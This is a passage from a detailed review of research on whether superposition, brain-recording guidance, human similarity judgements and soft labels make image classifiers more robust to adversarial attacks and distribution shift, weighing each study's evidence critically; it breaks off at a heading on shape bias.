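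Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions and 100 features, all at right angles, plus a 101st feature whose direction overlaps with each of the others by 0.1. The network reads the 101st feature by measuring how far the layer's activity extends in its direction. If one of the other features is active at strength 1, the reading is only 0.1, which a threshold can remove. But if an attacker activates all 100 at strength 0.05, the reading is 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although the 101st feature is absent. The small effects add up, as they did across pixels in the linear unit of Goodfellow and colleagues.

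In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on an artificial task. Each input contained numbers that counted as evidence for different classes, and the correct class was the one with the largest total. They could therefore calculate the correct class after any change to the input. They trained small linear networks that had to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

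They used the directions of the features to calculate which perturbation should do the most damage. The perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. When the layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested.

This is clear causal evidence that superposition can make a network fragile. But the perfect robustness without superposition follows almost directly from the task. The totals define the correct answer, so a network with enough dimensions can calculate them exactly and be right whatever the attacker does. No simple formula defines the correct label of a photograph, so an image classifier with plenty of dimensions can still learn a rule that differs from human judgement.

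The theory also offers another explanation for why attacks on one network often work on others. When the inputs for different classes were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. This is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, since similar data could lead to both similar fragile features and similar overlaps between features.

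Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. If classes overlap in this layer, an attack should disturb other classes as well as the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual disturbances had a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. The correlation was calculated only from successful attacks, so attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, even though the classes overlapped little. Those attacks exploited either interference in earlier layers or something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary.

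Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to represent more of them, which generally also made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training led the networks to represent fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training as with it.

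Gorton and Lewis could not directly change or even measure superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Instead, they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features, and assumed that more superposition makes this harder. The activity of adversarially trained networks was easier to rebuild. Attacks also activated more features, with PGD raising the average number in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but they don't show that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust. Adversarial training might make the activity simpler in other ways, and activating many features could be a side effect of a successful attack.

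If superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, that is a reason to give features directions that don't overlap, which is one aspect of disentanglement. It isn't a reason to choose features that people use, because any features at right angles would avoid interference. Separate directions also wouldn't remove the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found. An attacker could still change such a feature with a tiny perturbation, even if it had its own direction.

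Avoiding overlap also limits how many features a network of a given size can represent. The robot scenes had seven factors and the β-VAEs had at least ten units, so each factor could have its own unit. A classifier for varied photographs probably needs far more features, and to avoid overlap it would have to add dimensions or give up some features. Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off, because superposition allows a network to work like a much larger one. Compressing a code could even increase overlap. When Stevinson and colleagues used stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, the network's activity occupied fewer dimensions and attacks followed the predicted interference more closely.

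The best-supported benefit of disentanglement is therefore limited robustness to distribution shift. A predictor can cope better with a change that was absent from its own training data, provided that the encoder's training data included it. The evidence does not establish a similar benefit for new combinations of factors or for adversarial attacks. To test adversarial robustness properly, researchers could train two groups of encoders on the same images, giving only one group the information about pairs that leads to disentangled codes. They could then attack the pixels with strong, adaptive methods and compare the two groups' robust accuracy at equal ordinary accuracy.

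## Does training on brain recordings make networks more robust?

Separating factors such as position and hue requires someone to decide which factors matter. Researchers can avoid that decision by recording how a brain responds to pictures and training a network to respond in a similar way. The network might then pick up whatever makes the brain's code robust, even if nobody knows what that is. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* offers some support for this idea, reporting that adversarial robustness was the only robustness measure that predicted how well networks matched neural responses to naturalistic images. That is a correlation, but researchers can test directly whether training on brain recordings makes networks more robust by training otherwise identical networks with and without brain data and then attacking both.

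### Adding brain activity to the loss

The usual method, called neural co-training or neural guidance, gives a network two outputs that share their earlier layers. Let f(x) be the activity of the shared layers for an image x. A "task head" t turns this activity into a class label, and a "neural head" n turns it into an estimate of the brain's response. Training minimises the average over images of

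ℓ( t(f(x)), y ) + α · ‖ n(f(x)) − r(x) ‖²

The first term is the ordinary classification loss for an image with the correct label y. In the second, r(x) is the brain's response to the same image, written as a list of numbers, and α is the weight given to matching that response. Both terms change the shared layers, so these layers have to learn features that help with both classifying the image and matching the brain's response. After training, the researchers remove the neural head and attack the classifier.

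Brain experiments typically cover only thousands of images, whereas ImageNet has more than a million. Many researchers therefore train a second network, a predictor, on the recorded responses and use it to estimate the response r(x) to images that the person or animal never saw. The classifier then learns from these estimates, so it can learn only what the predictor has captured about the brain's responses. Another method trains the network to represent two images similarly when they produce similar brain activity.

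### Mice, macaques and an artificial V1

Li and colleagues published one of the first tests in 2019. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while matching one of its layers to activity in mouse V1, as Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026) explain in *Monkey upload*. The network became more accurate on images with random noise and under adversarial attack. Matching the layer to random representations, or to features from an ordinary image classifier, helped much less.

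Safarani and colleagues did a similar experiment in 2021 with V1 recordings from monkeys. Jain and colleagues report that accuracy improved on 9 of 14 types of corruption, and that robustness rose steadily with the amount of neural data. But accuracy on unaltered images was 46.3%, compared with 49.3% without the recordings.

A different approach is to build a model of V1 into the network. In VOneNet, Dapello and colleagues (2020) placed a fixed, V1-like front end before an ordinary convolutional network. AIwire (2020) reported a four-fold improvement in resisting adversarial attacks across three networks. That figure means little without the baseline, since rises from 5% to 20% and from 20% to 80% are both four-fold.

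Fixed front ends also make robustness harder to measure. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that putting a fixed blurring layer in front of a network alters the gradients that attackers use, so it is hard to tell whether the network is more robust or the attack is just weaker. The same concern applies to a V1-like layer.

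In 2022, Dapello and colleagues matched the later layers of a network to recordings from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. According to Jain and colleagues, the network became more similar to IT even for animals and images left out of training. It also became more robust to attack and agreed better with people's behaviour. However, the attacks were extremely weak, changing each pixel value by at most 1/1020, a sixteenth of the RobustBench limit for ImageNet.

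### Guidance from seven areas of the human brain

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used human brain recordings to test whether training on some visual areas improves robustness more than training on others. If the ventral stream separates representations of different objects step by step, as DiCarlo and Cox proposed, networks trained on recordings from later areas should be more robust.

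The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which people viewed thousands of photographs in an fMRI scanner with a very strong 7-tesla magnet. The main analysis used one person, who had seen 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times. Shao and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-18 to predict responses in each of seven visual areas: V1, V2, V4 and four areas further along the visual pathway (VO, PHC, LO and TO). On photographs held back from training, the predictions correlated with the real responses far better than predictions from models trained on shuffled data.

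They then trained seven more ResNet-18 networks to classify photographs from 50 ImageNet categories, each with guidance from one of the predictors. Four other networks served as controls:

| Control | What the neural head learned to match | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing (the network had no neural head) | baseline |
| Random | the outputs of an untrained predictor | any second task improves robustness |
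| V1-shuffle and TO-shuffle | predicted brain responses to a different, randomly chosen image | noise that resembles brain activity improves robustness |

Under PGD attacks of various sizes, the four controls were about equally vulnerable, and all seven guided networks were more robust. The networks guided by V1 and V2 improved the least, by about the same amount. The V4 network improved more, the LO, VO and PHC networks more still, and the TO network the most.

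The order was the same under AutoAttack and three other attacks. It also held when the networks supplied features for captioning images instead of classifying them. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the gains were smaller but followed the same pattern. Recordings from three other people produced a similar order.

This is good evidence that guidance can make a network more robust, but the rise along the ventral stream has other possible explanations. TO is a motion-sensitive area, and Shao and colleagues note that researchers seldom study it in connection with object recognition. It also had the cleanest fMRI signal and an especially accurate predictor, and they acknowledge that its lead might come from data quality rather than its role in processing shape.

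The shuffled controls are also less demanding than they look. When the target is unrelated to the image, the neural head can minimise its squared error by ignoring the shared layers and always predicting the average brain response. The mismatched responses therefore have little consistent effect on those layers. The untrained predictor is a better control in this respect because it always gives the same output for the same image, but its outputs lack the structure that a network acquires through training.

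A harder test would use a predictor trained on the same photographs but with, say, written captions instead of brain responses. If guidance from that predictor worked equally well, any well-trained network could provide the benefit. Li and colleagues ran a control of this kind, comparing brain data with an ordinary classifier's features. The brain data worked better, but the recordings came from mouse V1. The 2024 experiments with human recordings had no such control.

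*Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* gives another reason to doubt models that predict brain responses. The researchers trained several models on the Natural Scenes Dataset to predict responses in high-level visual areas. Their predictions for new images correlated with the real responses at more than 0.46. Yet changing pixel values by at most 3/255, too little for people to see, often changed the predictions dramatically.

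Learning to predict how a brain responds to ordinary photographs therefore did not make these models robust. The classifiers of Shao and colleagues received predictions only for unattacked images, so any fragility in the predictors did not necessarily carry over to them. But the brain's robustness is unlikely to simply pass through a predictor into the classifier.

### How large is the gain?

Shao and colleagues report most of their results as normalised accuracy, which is a network's accuracy under attack divided by its accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose one network scores 80% on unaltered images and 20% under attack, and another scores 60% and 18%. Their normalised accuracies are 0.25 and 0.30. The second network keeps a larger share of its accuracy but labels fewer attacked images correctly. Normalised accuracy is therefore useful for studying what guidance does to a network, but not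 for deciding which network to use.

The largest gain is 22%, according to the workshop slides *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024). The slides do not specify whether this gain is in normalised or absolute accuracy. If it is 22 points of normalised accuracy, and both networks score 80% on unaltered images, the absolute gain is 17.6 points.

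Adversarial training can improve robustness much more. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, it raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 70.9% at the larger attack limit. The comparison with neural guidance is rough because the images, number of classes and threat models all differ. Shao and colleagues had no adversarially trained control, so the gap on their task is unknown. One advantage of neural guidance is that it improved robustness under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits without training the networks on attacks.

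*Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports absolute figures for a related method, which replaces brain recordings with a computational model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and V1. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 scored 79% under a single-step attack with ε = 1/255. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison scored almost as high under AutoAttack, a much stronger test, with ε eight times as large.

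### The "human channel"

If brain guidance does help, knowing what networks learn from it might let engineers teach them the same thing without brain scans. One popular idea is that guidance might make networks rely more on low spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is the number of light–dark cycles that fit across an image. Low frequencies carry broad patches of light and dark, which are harder to disrupt with tiny changes than the fine detail and texture carried by high frequencies.

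A rival idea comes from work by Subramanian and colleagues on the frequencies people need to recognise objects. They found that noise in a narrow middle band, which they called the human channel, severely impaired recognition, while noise outside it, including at low frequencies, had little effect. Networks that concentrated more on this band also tended to be more robust.

Shao and colleagues tested both ideas in 2026. They first measured which frequencies their guided networks relied on by attacking the networks with perturbed images, each 224 pixels wide, and breaking each successful perturbation down into its frequencies. A perturbation of limited size should be concentrated at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. They then correlated each frequency band's share of the perturbation with the gain in robustness across the seven guided networks and three controls, measuring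 both relative to the unguided baseline.

| Cycles per image | Width of one cycle | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | more than 64 pixels | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | 16 to 32 pixels | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 4 to 8 pixels | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | 2 to 4 pixels | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 comes from only ten networks, which differed mainly in their source of guidance. Any property that changes steadily from V1 guidance to TO guidance would correlate with robustness across these networks, even if it had no effect on robustness.

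Shao and colleagues therefore trained new networks to rely on particular frequency bands. An image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Randomly changing the phases in a band destroys the outlines it carries without changing its energy. They scrambled the phases outside a chosen band in either 30% or 50% of the training images, and trained each kind of network five times from different starting points. They then tested the networks on unscrambled images, with PGD attacks from 1/255 to 7/255.

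Training networks to rely on the human channel made them less robust than the baseline, and stronger training reduced robustness further. The training did increase their reliance on the channel, as intended. Training networks towards both the human channel and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness, even though their pattern of reliance was closer to that of the guided networks.

Training towards low frequencies alone produced networks about as robust as the baseline or slightly more so. These networks relied on low frequencies far more than the brain-guided networks did, but gained less robustness. If relying on low frequencies was the main reason guidance works, the larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain. The small gain also makes it unlikely that scrambling training images is itself harmful, which might otherwise have explained the poor results for the human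 channel.

The researchers also scrambled only the human channel, to see whether networks need it. This reduced robustness, but less than scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image did. Training towards particular frequencies made the networks' representations little or no more similar to fMRI responses in V1, V4 and TO.

People rely on the human channel, and the more robust guided networks rely on it more, with an almost perfect correlation. Yet networks trained to use it became easier to attack. A network can learn to use the same frequencies as people without learning to extract the same information from them. Shao and colleagues also note that they changed only the training images, whereas the visual system's preferences for certain frequencies may depend on how neurons are wired. Building such preferences into individual units might have a different effect.

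### Training on V1, V4 and IT together

Jain and colleagues tried to improve on earlier work by matching three stages of a network to three areas of the macaque brain (V1, V4 and IT) at once. They used CORnet-Z, a small network whose stages correspond to areas of the ventral stream. The V1 data came from 166 neurons in two monkeys, and the V4 and IT data came from Majaj and colleagues' recordings of 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. They did not use a predictor. The network learned to classify CIFAR-100 images while matching the recordings for a separate, smaller set of pictures that the monkeys had seen.

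The total loss was the classification loss plus a weighted alignment loss for each area:

L = L_class + λ₁ · L_V1 + λ₂ · L_V4 + λ₃ · L_IT

The researchers compared three ways of measuring alignment. Deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA) passes network activity and brain activity through two small networks and rewards correlation between their outputs. InfoNCE rewards the network when its response to an image is closer to the brain's response to the same image than to the brain's responses to other images. VICReg rewards matching responses, keeps features varied, and discourages them from duplicating one another.

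Jain and colleagues trained each version ten times and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and JPEG compression, but not on adversarial attacks. They corrected for the number of comparisons, because 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average. They also repeated the training with shuffled recordings.

| Alignment loss | Corruptions with a reliable gain over no brain data | Effect of shuffling the recordings |
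|---|---|---|
| DCCA | none | much lower accuracy on all 19 |
| InfoNCE | contrast | none |
| VICReg | contrast, saturation, fog and frost | lower accuracy on 9 of the 19 |

(The abstract credits InfoNCE with two corruptions, but the detailed results name only contrast.)

Even the best version therefore made no reliable difference on 15 of the 19 corruptions. The networks were also only about 45% accurate on unaltered images. Jain and colleagues expected this from such a shallow network, which they chose for its correspondence to the brain, but we still don't know whether a stronger classifier would gain anything. Matching all three areas also made each pass through the training data take more than five times as long.

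The results do not show that matching three areas is better than matching one. The researchers compared single areas with the combination only for DCCA. Its only reliable gains were on pixelated and JPEG-compressed images, and they came from matching IT alone. The researchers did not test VICReg with single areas, so its four gains might have come from just one area.

DCCA trained on the correct recordings was no more robust than the baseline, so it gives no evidence that brain data help. Shuffling the recordings made DCCA much less robust, which shows only that the wrong brain data can do harm. The VICReg results are more convincing for contrast, fog and frost, because the correct recordings beat both the baseline and the shuffled recordings. For InfoNCE, shuffling made no difference, so its gain on contrast probably had nothing to do with how the brain responds to particular images.

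### Brain data or generic regularisation?

Regularisation is any constraint during training that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Adding a second task can have this effect whatever the task is, so some of the benefit of training on brain recordings could come from having a second task rather than from the information in the recordings.

Jain and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Federer and colleagues matched the early layers of CORnet-Z to V1 recordings from monkeys. The network became more accurate and coped better with wrong labels in its training data. But it improved by a similar amount when they replaced the recordings with random data that had similar statistics, or shuffled which response belonged to which image. The improvement seems to have come from the statistics of the data rather than from what the neurons had responded to.

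The shuffled controls of Shao and colleagues gained almost nothing, but the two results are compatible because the teams measured different things. Almost any regulariser helps a network cope with wrong labels by discouraging it from memorising them, whereas resisting an attacker is harder. The teams also supplied the brain data differently. Shao and colleagues had a predicted response for every training image, so the correct responses could shape how the network represented the images it was learning to classify.

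Shao and colleagues tested the role of regularisation directly by training five networks with different amounts of weight decay and no brain data. Stronger weight decay made the networks more robust to PGD. It also made them smoother, meaning that their loss changed more slowly as the pixels changed. An ordinary regulariser can therefore provide some robustness without any information about the brain.

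The brain-guided networks still resisted adversarial examples made for the ordinary network better than weight-decay networks of similar smoothness did, and those guided by later brain areas relied more on shape than on texture. But adversarial examples transfer best between similar networks, and the weight-decay networks had representations much closer to the ordinary network's. The transfer test therefore shows that brain guidance leads to an unusual solution, but not that this solution is harder to attack directly.

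Shao, Ma and colleagues now think the benefit lies in how the brain arranges categories. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024, revised 2025) reports that the brain's responses to each category become more compact and easier to separate with a flat boundary from earlier to later areas of the ventral stream. Guided networks can inherit these properties, which predict how much robustness they gain. The researchers also trained networks using only the arrangement of the categories, without matching the brain's response to each image. This was enough to reproduce, at least qualitatively, the pattern of larger gains from later areas.

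That result supports the idea of untangling, but it also makes brain recordings look less essential. Engineers can define compact, well-separated categories mathematically and build that property into a loss without scanning anyone. If this gave the same robustness, the recordings would have helped identify a useful property, but networks could have it without copying the rest of human vision.

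## Does training on human judgements make networks more robust?

Human judgements are much easier to collect than brain recordings. Researchers can ask thousands of people online what a picture shows, or which of three objects is least like the others, and then train a network on the answers. If the answers reflect the features people use, the network might learn those features too.

Research on training networks on human judgements often reports robustness to distribution shift, robustness to attack, and few-shot performance, which is how well a network learns new classes from a handful of labelled images. A good result on one of these does not imply a good result on the others.

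### Why a little agreement might be worse than none

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compare a person's sense of similarity with the distances inside a network, using yes-or-no questions of the form "is object i closer to j than to k?" They define representational alignment as the share of questions on which the two agree.

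Suppose a teacher wants to tell a student where a new object belongs among n familiar ones. Only the teacher can see the object, and the teacher can send only answers to such questions. If the two agree on every comparison, the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to d log n, where d is the number of dimensions in which the objects vary. If they disagree on a share ε of comparisons, the student will find that share of the answers misleading. It is like a noisy telephone line that flips each bit with probability ε. The useful information per bit on such a line is

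C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

and the student needs 1/C(ε) times as many answers as before:

| Disagreement ε | Useful information per answer | Answers needed, relative to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 bits | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | no number is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.12 bits | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |

The table is symmetrical because a student who knows that nine answers in ten are wrong can reverse them all and get nine in ten right. When half the answers are wrong, they are no better than coin flips. Class labels can be translated into such comparisons, so Sucholutsky and Griffiths predict that few-shot performance will follow a U-shaped curve, with good performance at high or very low alignment and poor performance in between.

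They also offer a proof that better-aligned networks are, on average, more robust to adversarial examples. The proof defines an adversarial example as the object on which student and teacher disagree most. It treats the number of disagreements about each object as a random draw that depends only on ε, so a lower ε reduces the expected largest number of disagreements. But real attackers search for the most damaging change rather than choosing at random, and a network that agrees with people about nearly all photographs may disagree with them about nearly all perturbed ones. The two CIFAR-10 networks of Nanda and colleagues similarly matched almost perfectly on ordinary images but not on constructed ones.

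### A test on 491 networks

To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 ImageNet networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They trained small classifiers on each network's representations, with 1 to 80 labelled images per CIFAR-100 class. The relationship between alignment and few-shot performance did look U-shaped, and alignment predicted about 20% of the variance with one image per class. The correlation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

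Three other tests measured robustness to distribution shift. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that fool most ImageNet networks, ImageNet-R of renditions such as paintings, toys and statues, and ImageNet-Sketch of black-and-white sketches. These are the average accuracies of the five networks with the highest alignment, the five closest to the average and the five with the lowest:

| Test | Highest alignment | Average alignment | Lowest alignment |
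|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.93% | 10.26% | 30.89% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.57% | 39.16% | 51.33% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.06% | 26.90% | 38.11% |

The ImageNet-A photographs, which researchers call "natural adversarial examples", are unperturbed, so doing well on them does not show that a network can resist an attacker.

The gaps in the table also make alignment look more important than it probably is. Accuracy on these tests has a correlation of 0.81 to 0.86 with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so some networks in the best group may just be better classifiers in general. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjusted for this across all 491 networks, the distance of a network's alignment from the average, in either direction, had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.24 with accuracy on the three tests. This accounts for about 3% to 6% of the remaining variance.

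The U-shape in the data also differs slightly from the one in the theory. In the theory, the lowest point is where a network agrees with people on half of all comparisons, while in the test it is at the average alignment of the 491 networks, which may not be half. The left side of the U may also depend heavily on one family of networks, BEiT, which had very low alignment and high few-shot performance. The collection includes four BEiT networks, enough to make up most of a group of five.

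Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment is "often a sufficient, but not necessary, condition" for learning from limited data, being robust and generalising well. The "not necessary" part is well supported, at least for distribution shift, because the five least aligned networks were three times as accurate on ImageNet-A as the five with average alignment.

A correlation cannot establish the "sufficient" part of the claim. Pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet raised both alignment and few-shot performance, and training a network to imitate another one seems to have done the same. More data could therefore make a network both more human-like and more capable without either causing the other. The theory also makes the awkward prediction that moving a network from low to medium alignment should make it worse.

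### Alignment and resistance to attack

A workshop study from October 2025 tested the correlation claim with real attacks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, took 144 networks and scored them on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library of tests that compare networks with brains and behaviour. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of the variance in robust accuracy that each type of benchmark explained, averaging over all the benchmarks of that type:

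| Type of benchmark | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to neural recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Match to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary, distorted and unusual images | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At the largest limit, which is only a quarter of the RobustBench limit for ImageNet, none of the three relationships was statistically significant. At the smallest limit, plain accuracy predicted robust accuracy best, probably because robust accuracy there still depends a lot on how well the network classifies in general.

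Some individual benchmarks correlated with robustness more strongly than the averages did. Networks whose responses to textures resembled those of V2 neurons tended to be more robust even at the largest limit, as did networks that classified objects by shape. But many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger limits. With 105 benchmarks and three limits, there are 315 correlations, some of which would look strong by chance.

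Hoak and colleagues also found that the robust networks had similar scores across the benchmarks, whereas the scores of many fragile ones varied widely. They take this as a sign that specific kinds of alignment lead to robustness. A simpler explanation is that some of the networks had been trained adversarially, which could have made them both robust and similar to one another.

Hoak and colleagues left out all seven networks with a VOneNet front end because AutoAttack could not run properly on their altered or masked gradients. They suspect that earlier work overestimated how robust these V1-like networks are.

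### What people see and where they look

The simplest way to train on human judgements is to change the labels. In CIFAR-10, a blurry picture that 70% of people call a cat and 30% call a dog has the label "cat", and ordinary training rewards a network for giving that label a probability of 1. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, instead trained networks on soft labels, which give the whole distribution of human answers (in this example, 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog). The soft labels came from CIFAR10H, a dataset of 511,400 judgements by 2,571 people about the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about 51 per image.

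Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on 9,000 of these images at a time, with either the original labels or the human ones. On other CIFAR-10 images, the human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On ImageNet pictures of related but different things, such as zebras for the class "horse", they raised it from 49.4% to 51.4%, a small gain in robustness to distribution shift. Cross-entropy, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes, improved more. The networks trained on human labels were much less confident when they were wrong.

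Other soft labels might have had the same effect. To check, the researchers took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them (trained them further) with several kinds of label. One alternative was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and needs no human judgements. Another gave every image in a class the same soft label, the average of the human labels for that class. These are the cross-entropies for three of the designs on a newer set of images collected to resemble CIFAR-10, where lower is better:

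| Labels used in fine-tuning | VGG | Pre-activation ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Average human label for the class | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Human label for each image | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Most of the improvement came from information about which classes people tend to confuse, not from judgements about particular images. For one network design, mixup did better than either kind of human label. Human labels also made one result slightly worse, raising DenseNet's cross-entropy from 0.14 to 0.17 when Peterson and colleagues scored the networks against the original labels of held-out CIFAR-10 images.

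The attack results are much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Under the single-step fast gradient sign attack, which changed pixel values by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, human labels raised accuracy for five of the eight designs, lowered it for two and left one unchanged. Average accuracy rose from about 21% to 24.5%. Under PGD, accuracy fell to 0% with the original labels and 1% with the human ones. Peterson and colleagues point out that the loss rose more slowly under PGD with human labels, and argue that these networks take more effort to attack. But a network that still misclassifies 99% of the images is not much safer because it makes those mistakes with less confidence.

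The effect may be small partly because people are rarely unsure what an image shows. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used CIFAR10H to score how uncertain each image's label is, and more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. For a clear photograph of a truck, the human soft label is nearly the same as the original label. It therefore gives the network almost no new information, even though an attacker can perturb clear photographs just as well as blurry ones.

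Networks can also be trained to rely on the image regions that people use, as Fel and colleagues did in 2022. Sucholutsky and Griffiths cite this work as a way to improve alignment, but also as evidence that networks with low alignment can be better classifiers. Such training could stop a network from recognising cows by the grass behind them, which should help when the background changes. But it does not directly limit how the network uses the pixels inside those regions, which an attacker can change as easily as those in the background.

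### Learning which objects belong together

Unlike class labels, odd-one-out judgements contain information about how similar things are, such as that a lizard is more like a dog than like a lemon. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues used these judgements to adjust the representations of trained networks with a linear transformation, while keeping similar images close together. Combined with an existing method for learning from few examples, the adjustment improved CIFAR-100 performance by 6.29% to 18.72%, depending on the network.

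That method left the network itself unchanged. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues then retrained whole networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025). The available human judgements covered too few pictures for this, so the researchers' method, AligNet, uses those judgements to build a teacher model that can produce as many artificial ones as needed.

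The teacher was SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained to match images with text. The researchers fitted a linear transformation to its representations to predict people's choices and how unsure they were. This raised the network's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, where guessing gives 33.3% and the noise ceiling is 66.7%. They then sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters and drew sets of three, with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.

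For each set, the teacher turns its three pairwise similarities into probabilities. If lizard and dog have a similarity of 3 and the other two pairs each have 1, the probability that lizard and dog belong together is

e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e¹) ≈ 0.79

so the lemon is the odd one out with a probability of 79%. A second network, the student, learns to give the same probabilities. A penalty on changes to its weights helps it keep what it already knew.

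The students came to agree with people much more often. A standard vision transformer, ViT-B, went from 34.9% agreement, barely better than guessing, to 60.5%. Before the training, it represented lizards much like some plants and fruits, because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, lizards were close to other animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether this made the networks more useful:

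| Test | What the network has to cope with | Effect of AligNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot classification on ten datasets | one labelled example per class | better in 32 of 40 cases |
| BREEDS | new subtypes of a known class, such as unfamiliar dog breeds | better for every network |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that fool most networks | 5.6 points better on average |
| ImageNet-C | corruptions such as noise and blur | 1.8 points better on average, but SigLIP networks slightly worse |
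| ImageNet-R | sketches, sculptures and other renditions | 1.4 points better on average, but SigLIP networks slightly worse |

Training on human judgements helps most when a network meets new examples of a familiar category. A network that groups animals together is more likely to recognise an unfamiliar breed as a dog, but learning that lizards resemble dogs doesn't help it recognise either in a noisy image. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that the method isn't meant for errors caused by corruption or artistic style.

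None of these tests involves an attacker. Muttenthaler and colleagues do compare AligNet with adversarial training, using figures for ViT-B from a survey. AligNet scored higher on ImageNet-A (15.2% against 8.8%) and lower on ImageNet-R (40.2% against 50.7%), and they judge the two methods about equal on average. But neither test includes the attacks that adversarial training is designed to resist, so the comparison gives no reason to think AligNet could replace it.

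The results are causal evidence that this kind of training improves robustness to some distribution shifts, but the human judgements may not account for all of the improvement, because the students also learn from a teacher that was a very strong network before it saw any human data. When ViT-B learned from the same teacher without the human adjustment, its agreement with people rose to 47.5%, about half of the full improvement. There is some evidence on BREEDS that the human adjustment matters. The teacher improved when the researchers fine-tuned it on its own artificial judgements, and some students overtook the original teacher on one of the four datasets.

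Similarity judgements also cannot replace ordinary training. A ViT-B trained only on the artificial judgements did almost as well as the other students on two of the BREEDS datasets. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size.

Every student ended up with high alignment, so the experiment doesn't settle whether medium alignment is harmful. It does suggest that stronger networks gain less from human judgements. SigLIP2, a stronger successor to SigLIP, improved on most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests, but the effect was negligible or harmful on ImageNet variants such as ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

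## Does relying on shape, or learning from infant-like images, help?

Human judgements record what people conclude about an image, but not which visual cues they used. People recognise objects mainly by shape, whereas many networks seem to depend more on texture, such as the pattern of fur or bark. Noise and rain easily disturb fine texture but leave an object's outline mostly intact, so a network that relied on shape might be more robust. Researchers have tried to encourage this by using training images in which texture doesn't help identify the object, and by starting training with images as blurred and faint as an infant's view.

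### The cue-conflict test

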